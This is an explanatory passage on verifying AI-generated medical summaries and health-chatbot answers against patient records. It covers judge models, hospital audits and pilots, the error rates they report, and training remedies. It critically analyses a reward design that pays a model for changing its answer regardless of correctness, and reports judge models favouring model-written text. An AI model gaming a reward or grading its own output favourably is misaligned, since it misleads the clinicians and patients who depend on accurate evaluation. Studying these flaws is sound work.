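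Software can check claims about wearable data in a similar way, by recalculating the figure from the raw readings. Suppose a chatbot tells Ana that her average resting heart rate rose from 60 in March to 64 in April. A program can average the readings for each month and compare the results with the claim. The program must use the watch's original readings, not data in which software has filled the gaps, as PH-LLM's developers filled theirs. If ten days in April were missing and the software gave each a typical value of 72, the April average would be 64, and the program would wrongly confirm the claim even though Ana's rate on the other 20 days was still 60.

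Recalculation also requires precise claims. "Your sleep has been worse lately" doesn't specify a period or a measure, and the answer may depend on whether the checker compares hours slept over a week or awakenings over a month.

### Finding what the text leaves out

Checking claims one by one can't reveal omissions, so a summary that gave only Ana's correct age would get a perfect score from VeriFact. To measure omissions, someone has to decide in advance what the summary should contain.

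Grolleau and colleagues used a method they call MedFactEval to check machine-written summaries for 30 patients at Stanford's hospital. For each patient, at least one senior physician read the original discharge summary and chose three facts that a good summary must include, such as a new diagnosis, a change of treatment or an essential follow-up. One of the 90 facts was that the patient would return the next week to have a small skin cancer removed. Ten language models, which the researchers call a jury, then decided by majority vote whether each summary included each fact. The jury also voted on whether the summary contradicted the fact.

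Omissions were the more common problem. When GPT-4o wrote the summaries from a single prompt, they included only 48% of the key facts. Contradiction rates ranged from 10% to 25% across the systems. In one case, doctors had switched a patient from one blood thinner, fondaparinux, to another, apixaban, but the summary said only that the patient started apixaban. A claim-by-claim check might have passed that statement, since it was true. Comparing the summary with a key fact showed that it left out the earlier treatment and the reason for the switch.

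To test the jury, seven physicians judged the same facts in 60 summaries, half from a system based on GPT-4o and half from one based on DeepSeek-R1. Their majority vote was the reference. The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement that two raters would reach by chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) ÷ (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of cases on which the raters agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree if each gave labels at their usual rate without looking at the case. Suppose the physicians and the jury each mark 65 of 100 facts as present. By chance, both would say "present" for 0.65 × 0.65 of the facts and "absent" for 0.35 × 0.35, so pₑ is 0.545. If they actually agree on 92 facts, kappa is (0.92 − 0.545) ÷ 0.455, or 0.82. If they agree on 86, it is 0.69.

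The jury's kappa was 81% for the GPT-4o summaries and 75% for the DeepSeek-R1 summaries. On the GPT-4o summaries, a single physician's kappa against the majority of the other six averaged 67%. Each system's summaries covered only 90 facts, so if about two thirds of those were present, the difference between 81% and 67% amounts to five or six facts. The 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from −1 to 29 percentage points.

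The researchers set out to show that the jury was at most 10 points worse than one physician. The GPT-4o result supports this. For the DeepSeek-R1 summaries, the jury was ahead by 2 points, with an interval from −11 to 15. The researchers report that this also met the standard, but the lower end of the interval is slightly past the 10-point limit.

The jury also had an easier job than VeriFact's judge model because it had to find one fact in a short summary, not search through years of notes. A summary could include all three key facts and still leave out a dangerous allergy. The physicians chose the facts from an existing discharge summary, so they were unlikely to include anything its author forgot. They could also accept facts suggested by models such as GPT-4o, which may have favoured facts that language models tend to include anyway.

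### Where judge models and clinicians disagree

Some failings are hard to express as a list of claims or key facts. A chatbot might recommend ibuprofen to someone with kidney disease, for example. Sayres and colleagues therefore wrote a rubric with 16 checks in five groups:

| Group | What the rater checks |
|---|---|
| Fidelity | Facts traceable to the record; a correct timeline; focus on the most relevant facts; no needless or intrusive personal details |
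| Robustness | Gaps in the data; conflicts in the data; abnormal results; no fixation on a few facts |
| Utility | Facts combined correctly; trends; information specific to the patient; clear reasons for advice |
| Safety | Advice that fits the patient's conditions, drugs and allergies; the right level of urgency |
| Equity | Cost and access to care; no bias or blame |

For most checks, the rater answers "yes", "no" or "not applicable". Clinicians and a judge model both applied the rubric to answers to the same 95 questions, and they often disagreed about which checks applied. Clinicians marked the check for abnormal results "not applicable" for about 60% of the questions, while the judge did so for 21%. The difference was reversed for the bias and stigma check, which clinicians marked "not applicable" for 7% to 10% of questions and the judge for 40% to 46%. Failure rates depend partly on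 these decisions, because an answer can't fail a check that the rater marked "not applicable".

Both also gave the answers general ratings from −1 to 1. For harm, a rating of 1 means that the answer was harmless:

| Rating | Rater | No record | Short profile | Full notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | Clinicians | 0.13 | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| Helpfulness | Judge model | 0.18 | 0.85 | 0.95 |
| Harm | Clinicians | 0.72 | 0.87 | 0.82 |
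| Harm | Judge model | 0.74 | 0.96 | 1.00 |

The judge's and clinicians' ratings were close for answers written without a record but diverged once the answers contained personal details. The judge rated every answer based on the full notes as harmless, while the clinicians did not rate all of them that way. The judge also rated answers based on the full notes as significantly more helpful than those based on the short profile, but the clinicians' ratings don't show this difference.

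The judge's instructions probably explain some of this. Under them, the judge had to give a low helpfulness rating to any answer that was safe but entirely generic, so an answer could earn credit almost automatically by mentioning the patient's own data. Clinicians may have been more likely to consider whether those details were right and whether they mattered. A company that relied on the judge alone would conclude that giving the model more of the record is always better and carries no risk.

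*Artificial Authority* (Genovese, Hegstrom and colleagues, 2026), a review of studies of judge models in healthcare, found that these models agree with clinicians best on objective questions, such as whether a statement is factually correct. In one of the studies, five open models rated 1,080 answers to patients' general medical questions. On average, they matched the clinicians' labels 98% of the time on whether an answer agreed with medical consensus, but only 68% on whether content was missing and 70% on how much harm the answer could cause.

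The 98% is partly due to how good the answers were, since a judge that approved nearly everything would also have scored well. But the models also caught almost all of 35 plausible answers that the researchers had deliberately made wrong. Those errors contradicted general medical knowledge, whereas a false claim about one patient's test result usually doesn't.

Judge models can also favour text that a model wrote. In another study in the review, a judge based on GPT-4 scored summaries by GPT-3.5 above human-written ones, even when human raters preferred the human-written ones. This matters for VeriFact because in the preprint Llama both wrote the summaries and judged them. The comparison with clinicians' labels gives some protection against this bias, but a hospital that used the same model for both jobs without such a comparison would not have that protection.

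A jury may not solve these problems. Grolleau and colleagues found that their jury agreed with physicians much better than any of its members did alone. But Genovese and colleagues describe a study of record summaries in which the best single judges were more reliable than juries. One judge in that study took 22 seconds per summary, compared with about ten minutes for a physician, and its scores had an intraclass correlation of 0.82 with the physicians' scores. Models that learned from similar text may also make the same errors, and a majority vote can't correct an error that most of the jury makes.

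### False alarms

Duke University's health system tested a judge model on the output of Scout, an assistant that searches a patient's chart for clinicians and cites a source for each claim. Gao, Balu and colleagues, in *A Randomized Controlled Trial and Pilot of Scout*, adapted VeriFact's method and used GPT-4.1 as the judge. It flagged 51 claims in 70 of Scout's outputs, 27 as hallucinations and 24 as contradictions of the chart. The researchers then checked every claim in the outputs for five patients by hand:

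| Judge's label | Chart supported the claim | Chart didn't support the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Supported | 170 | 0 |
| Flagged | 11 | 6 |

The judge was wrong about 11 of the 17 claims it flagged. In several cases it missed evidence in the chart that Scout had cited correctly. In others it treated an accurate paraphrase as an error, or flagged the absence of information that nobody had asked for. Of the remaining six claims, two were correct but lacked a proper citation. The real errors included outdated findings and symptoms listed in the wrong category.

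Sensitivity is the share of unsupported claims that the judge flags, here 6 out of 6. Specificity is the share of supported claims that it passes, here 170 out of 181, or 93.9%. The false-alarm rate is the remaining 6.1%. Even this low rate made most of the flags wrong, because supported claims were far more common than unsupported ones. The judge flagged 9.1% of the claims, almost three times the 3.2% that the chart didn't support.

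If *e* is the true share of unsupported claims, the share the judge flags, *f*, is

f = sensitivity × e + (1 − specificity) × (1 − e)

The first part counts the errors it catches, and the second counts its false alarms. Solving for *e* gives

e = (f + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Epidemiologists use the same correction when they estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test.

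Suppose a judge has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 97%, and a model makes 10,000 claims, of which 100 are unsupported. The judge catches 90 of those, but it also flags 297 of the 9,900 supported claims. It therefore reports an error rate of 3.9% when the true rate is 1%. The distortion is much smaller when errors are common:

| True error rate | Rate the judge reports | Share of flags that are right |
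|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 3.4% | 13% |
| 1% | 3.9% | 23% |
| 5% | 7.4% | 61% |
| 20% | 20.4% | 88% |

False alarms can also make an effective fix look weak. If a change to the model halved the true error rate from 1% to 0.5%, the reported rate would fall only from 3.9% to 3.4%, and a developer might decide that the change wasn't worth making.

The formula can correct for this only if the specificity is accurate. With a reported rate of 3.9%, a specificity of 97% gives a true rate of 1%, but a specificity of 96.5% gives 0.4%. People would have to check about 4,500 supported claims to measure a 3% false-alarm rate to within half a percentage point. At the VeriFact clinicians' pace, that would take one reader about 180 hours.

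A specificity measured on one set of texts may not apply to another. The five outputs that the Duke researchers checked by hand averaged 3.4 flags each, compared with 0.7 across all 70, so they probably weren't typical. If the other outputs contained about as many claims each, the judge flagged roughly 2% of all claims. Applying the 93.9% specificity to that figure gives an error rate of about −4%, which is impossible, so the judge must have raised false alarms less often on the other outputs.

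Missed errors, by contrast, lower the measured error rate. The judge in the Google study flagged 2% of answers for groundedness. If its sensitivity were 80% and its specificity 99%, the true rate would be about 1.3%. With a sensitivity of 50% and a specificity of 99.8%, the true rate would be 3.6%.

Sensitivity is the harder of the two to measure because unsupported claims are rare. Even when a judge catches six out of six, the 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity extends down to 54%. Reading the claims a judge flags reveals false alarms but not misses, so someone also has to read claims it passed. The Duke researchers read 170 of those and found no errors, which is still consistent with an error rate of up to about 1.8% among the claims the judge passes.

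## What has happened when hospitals and patients used these tools?

Hospitals adopted these tools quickly. By June 2026 Epic's chart-summary feature was running more than 16 million times a month, nearly three times as often as in November 2025, according to Idem Labs' *Activated, Not Audited* (2026), a white paper that argues for outside audits. Researchers have checked only a small fraction of such summaries against the patients' charts, and their results range from reassuring to alarming, partly because they counted different things.

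### Epic's summaries of hospital stays

Bodanki, Capone and colleagues used an automatic checker much like VeriFact to audit Epic's IP Insights, which summarises inpatients' charts, in a seven-hospital health system. They posted a preprint at the end of August 2026, and Yesil Science's *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (2026) gives the main figures. IP Insights wrote 706 summaries for 445 hospital stays. On average, it used 5.8% of the available notes.

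For a patient with 400 notes, that is about 23. Using so few isn't always a fault, because recent notes often repeat text from older ones. But the summary will almost certainly omit any fact that appears only in the other 377 notes.

The researchers developed their hallucination detector on 30 summaries, then tested it on five others, where its labels matched physicians' decisions on 286 of 295 claims (96.95%). It flagged 11.79% of the 40,452 claims in the remaining 671 summaries, or about seven of the 60 claims in an average summary.

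The nine disagreements are about 3% of the claims in the five summaries. If those summaries were typical, correcting for the disagreements would lower the rate from 11.8% to about 9% if all nine were false alarms, or raise it to about 15% if all nine were misses.

Five summaries are too few to make even that range reliable. Claims from the same summary concern the same patient and draw on the same notes, so one unusual chart could change the result. As with VeriFact, high overall agreement is weak evidence that the detector finds most errors. The validation makes it unlikely that most of the flags were wrong, as most were in the sample Duke's researchers checked by hand, but it can't distinguish a true rate of 8% from one of 16%.

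Yesil Science says nearly one in eight of the tool's facts were fabricated, which overstates the evidence. Some flagged claims are probably false alarms, and others may be real facts with a wrong date. The rate also doesn't measure how many errors could have harmed a patient.

The summaries often changed when the tool wrote them again. Of 385 pairs of regenerated summaries, 32.7% had identical wording and 37.9% had the same meaning. Of the roughly 259 pairs that differed in wording, only about 20 had the same meaning. Some changes may have been correct, if new notes had arrived in the meantime. Two summaries can also differ without either being false, for example if only one mentions an old stroke, but a doctor who reads one version doesn't know what another would have included.

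In a survey, 97.8% of clinicians found the tool easy to use, and 45.9% felt comfortable relying on its output with little verification. The second figure seems worryingly high because an average summary had about seven flagged claims, though Yesil Science takes it as a sign of distrust.

### Stanford's pilot

Doctors at Stanford reported far fewer problems with MedAgentBrief, which the university's researchers built. Grolleau, Liang and colleagues tested it in a 24-bed hospital unit from August to October 2025. The tool ran on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each night it drafted an account of every patient's stay from the doctors' notes, revised it and checked it for hallucinations. The unit's 11 physicians received the drafts by email and could use, edit or ignore them. They used text from the drafts in 219 of 384 discharges (57%).

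The physicians also gave feedback on 100 drafts. They reported omissions in 25, inaccuracies in 20 and hallucinations in two, according to Stanford University's *AI eases burden of hospital discharge summaries* (2026). They judged that 88 of the drafts had no potential for harm even without editing, 11 might cause mild harm, and one was likely to cause moderate harm. (Stanford's announcement gives 21 for mild harm, which would bring the total to 110.)

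The draft with the most serious rating correctly recorded that a patient had switched from intravenous to oral antibiotics. It left out that the patient had finished a nine-day course and was taking the oral drug to prevent infection because of an unrelated condition. Another doctor could have mistaken the oral drug for a continuation of the treatment. Two independent reviewers later judged that the draft posed no risk.

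Many of the omitted facts weren't in the notes the tool had read. Some were about events that happened after it wrote the overnight draft, and others were laboratory and pathology results stored elsewhere in the record, as epocrates' *AI hospital summaries used safely, cut physician burnout* (2026) explains. Other drafts didn't fully convey the doctors' uncertainty about a diagnosis, according to TechTarget's *Agentic AI discharge summaries linked to safety, clinician wellbeing*. The researchers counted this as an omission, but leaving out the word "possible" can also turn a doctor's suspicion into an unsupported claim.

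The feedback probably makes the tool look somewhat better than it was. The physicians had used 88 of the 100 drafts they gave feedback on. They gave feedback on only 12 of the 165 drafts they hadn't used, and if they ignored some of those because they were poor, the sample misses some of the worst drafts.

Average burnout scores fell from 1.75 to 1.20 on a scale from 0 to 4. Only ten physicians completed the surveys, and two of their scores rose. The study had no comparison group, so another change on the unit could explain the improvement.

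The median time spent on a discharge summary fell from 10.7 to 7.8 minutes, but the difference was not statistically significant. Two of the seven physicians with earlier data took longer than before. Yet nearly a third of the physicians estimated that they saved more than 15 minutes per summary, which is longer than the whole task took, according to the logs. The logs may leave out time spent reading elsewhere in the chart. The researchers explain the gap by saying that checking a draft feels like less effort than writing one.

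Epic also reports that clinicians at several organisations finish discharge summaries 20% to 30% faster with its own tool (Fierce Healthcare's *Epic expands AI roadmap, previews Factory to build and orchestrate AI agents*). That figure is plausible, since the time fell by 27% at Stanford, but the saving in minutes is small.

Stanford kept using MedAgentBrief for six months after the pilot. It turned the tool off in April 2026 because its record-system supplier was about to introduce a similar one. The pilot's safety results don't cover the replacement.

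### Why doctors' reports and audits differ

Stanford's physicians reported hallucinations in 2% of drafts, while the detector flagged 12% of the claims in Epic's summaries. The difference is larger than it looks because the first figure is a share of drafts and the second a share of claims. The average Epic summary had seven flagged claims, so if summaries were counted the way drafts were, most would count as containing a hallucination.

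Much of the difference probably comes from the way people read. Part of it may be real, since MedAgentBrief checked its own drafts before sending them. The definitions may also differ, because Stanford's physicians recorded inaccuracies separately from hallucinations and the detector may have flagged both.

A summary of 60 claims might put a scan on the wrong day, give a slightly wrong potassium result and list a drug that the patient stopped taking on Tuesday. The patient's doctor might skim it before discharge, delete the drug and report one inaccuracy with no potential for harm. An auditor who checked every claim against the record would find all three errors. Both would accurately report what they found, but the doctor would miss two errors, and the audit wouldn't show whether any of the three could have caused harm.

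Doctors can also notice omissions, the most common problem at Stanford, which a claim-by-claim audit misses.

Evaluators in Nairobi assessed 1,469 responses from an assistant that advises primary care clinicians and found hallucinations in 50 of them (3.4%), according to *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*. In one, the assistant read "FGC" as "female genital circumcision" when the clinician meant "fair general condition". In another, it stated that a patient had no signs of dehydration, although the clinician's note didn't mention hydration. The evaluators also counted errors of general medical knowledge as hallucinations, such as treating an oxygen level of 95% as abnormal at Nairobi's altitude, so fewer than 3.4% of responses made unsupported claims about the patient.

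### Less editing but more errors

Doctors are supposed to correct a draft before it enters the record. Small, Austrian and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model*, tested how well this works at NYU Langone, a hospital system in New York. They had two accounts of each of 100 hospital stays from December 2023, one by the patient's own clinicians and one by a tool inside Epic that used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

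Ten junior doctors edited the accounts without being told which ones the tool had written. They had ten minutes to read each patient's record and three minutes to improve each account. The researchers then measured how much of the text had changed:

percentage edited = character changes ÷ length of the longer version × 100%

The figure was 31.5% for the tool's accounts and 44.8% for the clinicians'. This could mean the tool's accounts were better, or that the editors overlooked more faults in them. The measure also doesn't reflect how important a change is. Correcting a nodule's size from 6 mm to 8 mm changes one character, while rewriting a clumsy but accurate sentence might change a hundred.

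Eight senior doctors gave 200 ratings comparing the edited versions. They found the tool's versions more complete. In 129 ratings (64.5%), they saw no difference in invented or incorrect content. The clinicians' version had fewer such errors in 52 ratings and the tool's version in 19. In 43 of the 52, the clinicians' version was only slightly better, so most of the errors were probably minor.

Small and colleagues suggest automation bias, the tendency to trust polished output from a machine and overlook its mistakes, as one possible cause. Doctors who write a summary themselves have to find each fact in the chart, while doctors who edit a draft may look only for sentences that seem wrong. Suppose a draft states that the last eye examination of Ana, the invented patient, was normal, but her chart contains no eye examination. A doctor writing from scratch would not mention one, but a doctor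 editing the draft may keep the sentence because there is no particular reason to doubt it.

In Becker's Hospital Review's *How NYU Langone is combating 'automation bias'*, Small says that busy people are especially prone to automation bias because copying and pasting is so easy. *Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries* (Yesil, 2026) reports a similar problem in emergency departments, where doctors missed some AI errors before discharge papers reached patients.

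However, the NYU experiment can't show that automation bias caused the extra errors. The editors didn't know which drafts came from a machine, though they may have guessed from the style. If they trusted those drafts more, they may have done so because the drafts read well. The researchers also didn't count the errors before editing, so the tool's drafts may already have contained more.

The tool's design made that likely. The older models couldn't process the notes from a whole hospital stay at once, so the software summarised each note, then each day, and then the changes between days. Small and colleagues report that this often put events in the wrong order. Newer models can process all the notes together, which makes this workaround unnecessary.

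### How good are doctors' own summaries?

Other hospitals have compared unedited machine drafts with doctors' summaries, without telling the reviewers which was which. At the University of California, San Francisco, 22 senior doctors reviewed both summaries for 100 hospital stays. The model's summaries contained more errors, but average harm scores were low for both. On a scale from 0 to 7, the model's summaries averaged 0.84 and the doctors' averaged 0.36 (*Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries* (2025)).

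*Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries* describes a study at a Dutch university hospital in which eight clinicians compared 292 pairs of summaries, each with one version by a doctor and one by a model. They rated the two versions about equally correct but the model's less complete. Both reviewers of a pair trusted the doctor's version in 95.5% of cases and the model's in 85.3%. They rejected nine of the model's summaries outright.

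The model did much better in London. *AI discharge summaries outperform doctors in London trial* (Yesil, 2026) reports that researchers assessed 645 discharge summaries drafted by GPT-4o mini, a small and old model, and 649 written by clinicians at five hospital sites. Reviewers gave 26.2% of the drafts a score of 3 or more for potential harm from missing or incorrect information, compared with 45.1% of the clinicians' summaries. For the post-discharge plan, the figures were 26.8% and 51.5%.

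The London doctors' summaries seem to have been poor, which helps explain why the model did better. Doctors in a hurry leave things out, and a model that covers every section has an advantage when reviewers penalise missing information. The result is a good reason to use drafts in such hospitals, but it doesn't show that the drafts were well grounded, since a quarter of them had a harm score of 3 or more. The London study also used old records, so nobody acted on the drafts.

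### The UCLA trial

A randomised trial can separate a tool's effects from other changes in a hospital. In UCLA's trial of Epic's chart summaries for outpatient clinics, Chin, Zhu and colleagues randomly assigned 284 clinicians to have access to the tool or work as usual for 90 days in early 2026. They posted the results as a preprint in August. Yesil Science's *Clinicians reject AI tool despite lower burnout* (2026) summarises them.

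Epic's software automatically produced 74,474 summaries, and clinicians interacted with 14.2% of them. That share fell from 21.5% in the first month to 10.5% in the third. Counts of how often the software runs, such as the 16 million a month, are therefore a poor guide to how often anyone reads the result.

The clinicians' workload score fell by 27.4 points on a 400-point scale, and their burnout score fell by 0.20 points. The tool saved 1.2 seconds per charting encounter. Most clinicians rarely opened the tool, so the drop in burnout is surprising. The summaries may have helped a lot in a few difficult cases. But the clinicians knew whether they had the tool and rated their own workload and burnout, so those who had it may have reported feeling better because they expected to.

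More than half of the users (57.1%) raised concerns about inaccurate information or the tool's limitations. That figure combines two kinds of complaint and counts users instead of summaries, so it isn't an error rate. The trial's registration, UCLA's *Epic Generative Artificial Intelligence Chart Summarization Tool*, lists outcomes including workload, time, satisfaction and patient experience, but not the accuracy of the summaries, so the best-designed trial so far can't show how often the tool made unsupported claims.

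Satisfaction varied widely between hospitals. The net promoter score is the percentage of users who would strongly recommend a product minus the percentage who wouldn't. It was −22 at UCLA, while an Epic tool called Inpatient Insights scored +58 at Inova Health System, according to a conference abstract from the American Medical Informatics Association (AMIA). Only 22 clinicians took part in the Inova pilot. The setting may matter too, because inpatients tend to accumulate notes much faster than clinic patients.

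### Chatbots connected to personal data

Patients have no colleague or audit team to check an answer, and most of the evidence about their experience is anecdotal. The best-documented case is that of Geoffrey Fowler, a *Washington Post* columnist, whose article also ran in The Philadelphia Inquirer as *I let ChatGPT analyze a decade of my Apple Watch data* (2026). In January 2026, Fowler connected ChatGPT Health to ten years of data, including 29 million steps and 6 million heartbeat measurements. When he asked for simple scores for his heart health and longevity, the chatbot gave him an F.

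Fowler's doctor disagreed with the chatbot's assessment and told him that his risk of a heart attack was very low. The cardiologist Eric Topol called the assessment "baseless". The chatbot's grade rose to a D after Fowler added his medical records. When he repeated the question in new conversations, the grade ranged from F to B.

The article describes several failures of grounding. ChatGPT repeatedly failed to retain Fowler's age, sex and some recent vital signs, and sometimes didn't use blood tests it had access to. These facts were in his data but didn't affect the answers. The changing grades also suggest that the answer depended heavily on something other than his data.

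Other errors came from the data. Fowler's recorded resting heart rate jumped whenever he got a new watch, probably because the devices measured it differently. ChatGPT still treated the readings as a clear sign of his health. It also relied heavily on the watch's estimate of VO2 max, the most oxygen a person can use during exercise. Independent researchers have found that these estimates are 13% too low on average.

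Claude gave Fowler a C, and later grades between C and B−. It also took the VO2 max estimate too much at face value.

OpenAI replied that it couldn't reproduce the large swings in the grade. It said ChatGPT might weigh connected sources slightly differently from one conversation to the next, and it promised more stable answers before a wider release. Anthropic said Claude's grades varied because chatbot output normally varies. Both companies said their products don't provide clinical assessments, although both chatbots had graded his heart when he asked.

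Fowler's doctor ordered another blood test, which neither chatbot had suggested. MedCity News' *WaPo Columnist and CMS Official Provide Dueling Narratives of ChatGPT Health* (2026) asks whether the test was necessary or whether the doctor ordered it partly to reassure him. If it was unnecessary, a chatbot's bad grade led to care he didn't need. The article contrasts his experience with an American health official's favourable account, which is also an anecdote.

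Fowler tested an early version that was available only through a waitlist. His experience shows that these failures can happen, but not how often or whether the version released in July has the same problems.

Most measured rates come from research systems. Heydari and colleagues had their health agent write summaries for 30 people from wearable data, laboratory results and text. Five clinicians reviewed the summaries and judged that 83% had little or no potential for harm, 15% could cause mild harm, and 2% could cause moderate to severe harm. Like Stanford's physicians, they rated possible harm, so their ratings don't show how many claims lacked support. In the Google study by Sayres and colleagues, 2% of answers contained unsupported claims. That figure is closer to what a patient would want to know, but a judge model produced it and no patient used the answers. No company appears to have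 published such a rate for a consumer chatbot connected to its users' own records.

### What regulators require

No regulator appears to require companies to test specifically whether these tools' claims are supported by the patient's data. In January 2026 Marty Makary, the head of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), said the agency should "get out of the way as a regulator" to encourage AI. He made an exception for products that make "medical or clinical claims" without FDA review. OpenAI and Anthropic say their chatbots only provide information, but information about a patient, such as "your resting heart rate has risen", can be false.

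Hospitals may not test the tools either. Idem Labs estimates that 70% to 80% of AI features reach hospitals already switched on as part of their record software, without a formal process for choosing a supplier. The estimate comes from a paper promoting outside evaluation, so it may be too high.

Existing safety systems depend heavily on people noticing a problem and reporting it. Patients and their families are often the first to notice harm, but many don't know when a hospital is using AI, according to a Duke-Margolis (2026) white paper on AI and patient safety. Clinicians may also report less once a tool becomes routine. *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* (Yuksel, 2025) describes an assistant that a European university hospital piloted with 28 physicians for one month and then opened to the whole hospital. Over the next five months, 1,028 people used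 it in 14,910 conversations, but they gave less feedback than the 28 physicians had during the pilot.

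## Which remedies reduce unsupported claims, and at what cost?

Clinicians and patients catch only some unsupported claims, so developers have tried to prevent these claims or remove them before anyone reads the answer. They can change how they train the model, how it writes an answer, how the answer is processed afterwards, and the software around the model. The usual drawbacks are missed findings, extra computing and slower answers.

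### Rewarding a changed answer

Zafar and colleagues trained CORAL, their version of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out answers and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. If only correct answers score, the model can improve by getting better at guessing from the question. The researchers therefore found a similar-looking image with a different recorded answer for each training question, and had the model answer with both images:

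reward = 1 if the answer to the real image is correct + 0.5 if the two answers differ

The model gets a reward of 1.5 for a correct answer that changes when the image is swapped for a look-alike, and 1 for a correct answer that doesn't change. A wrong answer that changes still gets 0.5, so the model gains by changing its answer for any reason. When the look-alike is really the same picture, the reward encourages the model to answer inconsistently.

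These are the results on the researchers' 400 test questions:

| Measure | Original model | CORAL |
|---|---|---|
| Correct with the real image | 56.5% | 63.3% |
| Correct with a grey image | 43.5% | 51.0% |
| Correct with no image | 34.5% | 50.8% |
| Wrong with the real image but right with a shuffled one | 14.0% | 6.0% |
| Same answer with the real and shuffled images | 51.8% | 69.8% |

The fourth row is what Zafar and colleagues call the visual hallucination rate. It fell by 8 percentage points (95% confidence interval 4.25 to 11.75), and accuracy with the real images rose by nearly 7 points. But accuracy rose slightly more with grey images and by 16 points with no images, which means that much of what CORAL learned didn't require the image.

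The fall in the hallucination rate is also less impressive than it looks, because most of it would have happened just from CORAL changing fewer answers when the image was shuffled. Shuffling changed 48% of the original model's answers but only 30% of CORAL's, so CORAL had fewer chances to be wrong with the real image and right with the shuffled one. That alone would have cut the rate from 14% to about 9%. Shuffling turned 107 of the original model's correct answers into wrong ones, compared with 90 of CORAL's, although CORAL had more correct answers to lose.

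The researchers acknowledge that the last row is unfavourable to CORAL and suggest giving the changed-answer part of the reward more weight. Some evidence does favour CORAL. The hallucination rate fell most, by 14 points, on VQA-RAD, the only one of the four test benchmarks that didn't also supply training pairs. But each benchmark had only 100 test questions.

### Training on erased lesions

Gurram and colleagues trained MedScope-4B to change its answer when software erases a lesion from an image. They started with Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model. The first of three training stages used 16,000 images, including originals, copies with the lesion erased, control edits and ordinary images without a lesion.

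On the main test, the original Qwen model reported 42.0% of the erased lesions and MedScope-4B reported 9.6%. Accuracy on images with lesions also rose, from 75.8% to 84.9%, so MedScope-4B didn't improve by answering "absent" more often.

The model had also learned to do more than detect editing. A version from the first training stage denied lesions it had found in the original image 87% of the time when the whole lesion was erased and 20% when half was erased. When the lesion was erased and then pasted back, it did so only 7% of the time, although the image still contained an edit. The control edits in the training data helped. When unfamiliar software had edited another part of the image, a version trained without these controls denied 43% of intact lesions, and adding them cut that to 16%.

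The benefit didn't carry over to ordinary images. On the 103 pairs of colonoscopy frames, MedScope-4B reported a polyp in 2 of the polyp-free frames, compared with 15 for the original Qwen model. But its output for another 12 was a request for a better image, and it reported 36 of the 103 real polyps, compared with 40 for the original model, so its overall score on these frames didn't improve.

MedScope-4B also missed more disease on new data. On images from four datasets that weren't used in its training, it wrongly reported 8.3% of erased lesions, but it was correct on only 47.6% of the images that showed a lesion, compared with 74.1% for Gemini 4 Argon. It answered "absent" for all 148 X-rays of a collapsed lung in two test sets. Its first training stage had included only four images of the condition, and "absent" was the answer to about 80% of the 54 questions that named it, so a model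 could get most of those questions right in training without using the X-ray.

In the larger of those two sets, MedScope-4B also reported none of the collapsed lungs that the researchers had erased, so it would have scored perfectly if only the erased images had counted. When the researchers added X-rays from 150 patients with a collapsed lung and 150 without, the model found 53% of the collapsed lungs and raised false alarms on 5% of the X-rays without one.

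A later variant, MedScope-4B-N, was also trained on several thousand unedited colonoscopy frames and chest X-rays. At a hospital that had supplied no training data, it found 62% of polyps and correctly reported none in 99% of the polyp-free frames. It scored 0.61 there, better than MedScope-4B (0.42) and Gemini 4 Argon (0.53), though its lead over Gemini 4 Argon could be due to chance. On the four new datasets, the variant was correct on 60.7% of the images with lesions, but it now reported lesions in 22.0% of the images from which they had been erased.

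The researchers separated the effects of the two kinds of training data by comparing first-stage versions of the model. The score in each column is the evidence sensitivity gap, or its equivalent for unedited frames:

| Extra training data | Edited images | Unedited colonoscopy frames |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.28 | 0.21 |
| Edited images | 0.74 | 0.22 |
| Unedited pairs | 0.26 | 0.56 |
| Both | 0.74 | 0.51 |

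(The first two scores for edited images are averages over three training runs. The other figures come from single runs.)

Each kind of data raised the score on the test that resembled it but barely changed the score on the other. A developer who trained on erased lesions and tested only on them could honestly report a large improvement in grounding that doctors would not notice in practice. The researchers also tried 17 other training designs, and none met the standard they had set in advance. More unedited pairs would probably help, but they are scarce because few datasets mark which frames of a patient's video show the lesion.

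### Warnings and step-by-step reasoning

Changing the prompt takes much less work than retraining the model. The Mount Sinai researchers who planted invented details in patient cases also tried adding a one-line warning that the information might be inaccurate. Mount Sinai's *AI Chatbots Can Run With Medical Misinformation, Study Finds* reports that this significantly reduced how often models elaborated on the false detail. However, the warning addresses errors in the record and can't be expected to stop a model from misreading a correct one.

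Instructions can also increase unsupported claims, as when the request to rely on visual evidence made models more likely to describe missing images. No prompt or setting tested stopped models from reporting erased lesions. Besides the warning, which had made only a modest difference, Gurram and colleagues tried worked examples, the highest reasoning setting and a sharper image on the same three commercial models. In every condition, each model still reported between 37% and 66% of the erased lesions in a set of 150 cases.

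Step-by-step reasoning has worked better on medical knowledge. Kim and colleagues added "Let's think step by step" to questions so that the model wrote out its reasoning before answering and could detect mistakes. Of the techniques they compared, this gave the most consistent improvement, although the gains for newer models were moderate. Searching the internet or a medical database helped some models but did little for others.

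The questions came from Med-HALT, a benchmark that tests whether a model accepts a wrong answer someone suggests, recognises that none of the options is right, or spots a nonsensical question. In other items, the model must match medical articles with their titles and web links. None of these tasks requires reading a patient's record, so better scores don't show that a model will invent fewer mammogram results.

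The Google experiment provides more relevant, though indirect, evidence. Sayres and colleagues ran Gemini with its reasoning set to "high", and all the chronology errors they counted occurred at that setting. The setting may have prevented other errors, but they didn't test a lower one for comparison. Still, a hospital that already uses a reasoning model shouldn't expect that telling it to think harder will remove the remaining errors.

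### Copying sentences from the record

A stricter method stops the model from writing about the patient. The software numbers every sentence in the record, the model returns only the numbers of the sentences that answer the question, and the software copies those sentences into the answer. The model has no way to invent a mammogram result or multiply a dose incorrectly. A program can also easily check that the words come from the record by searching for an exact match.

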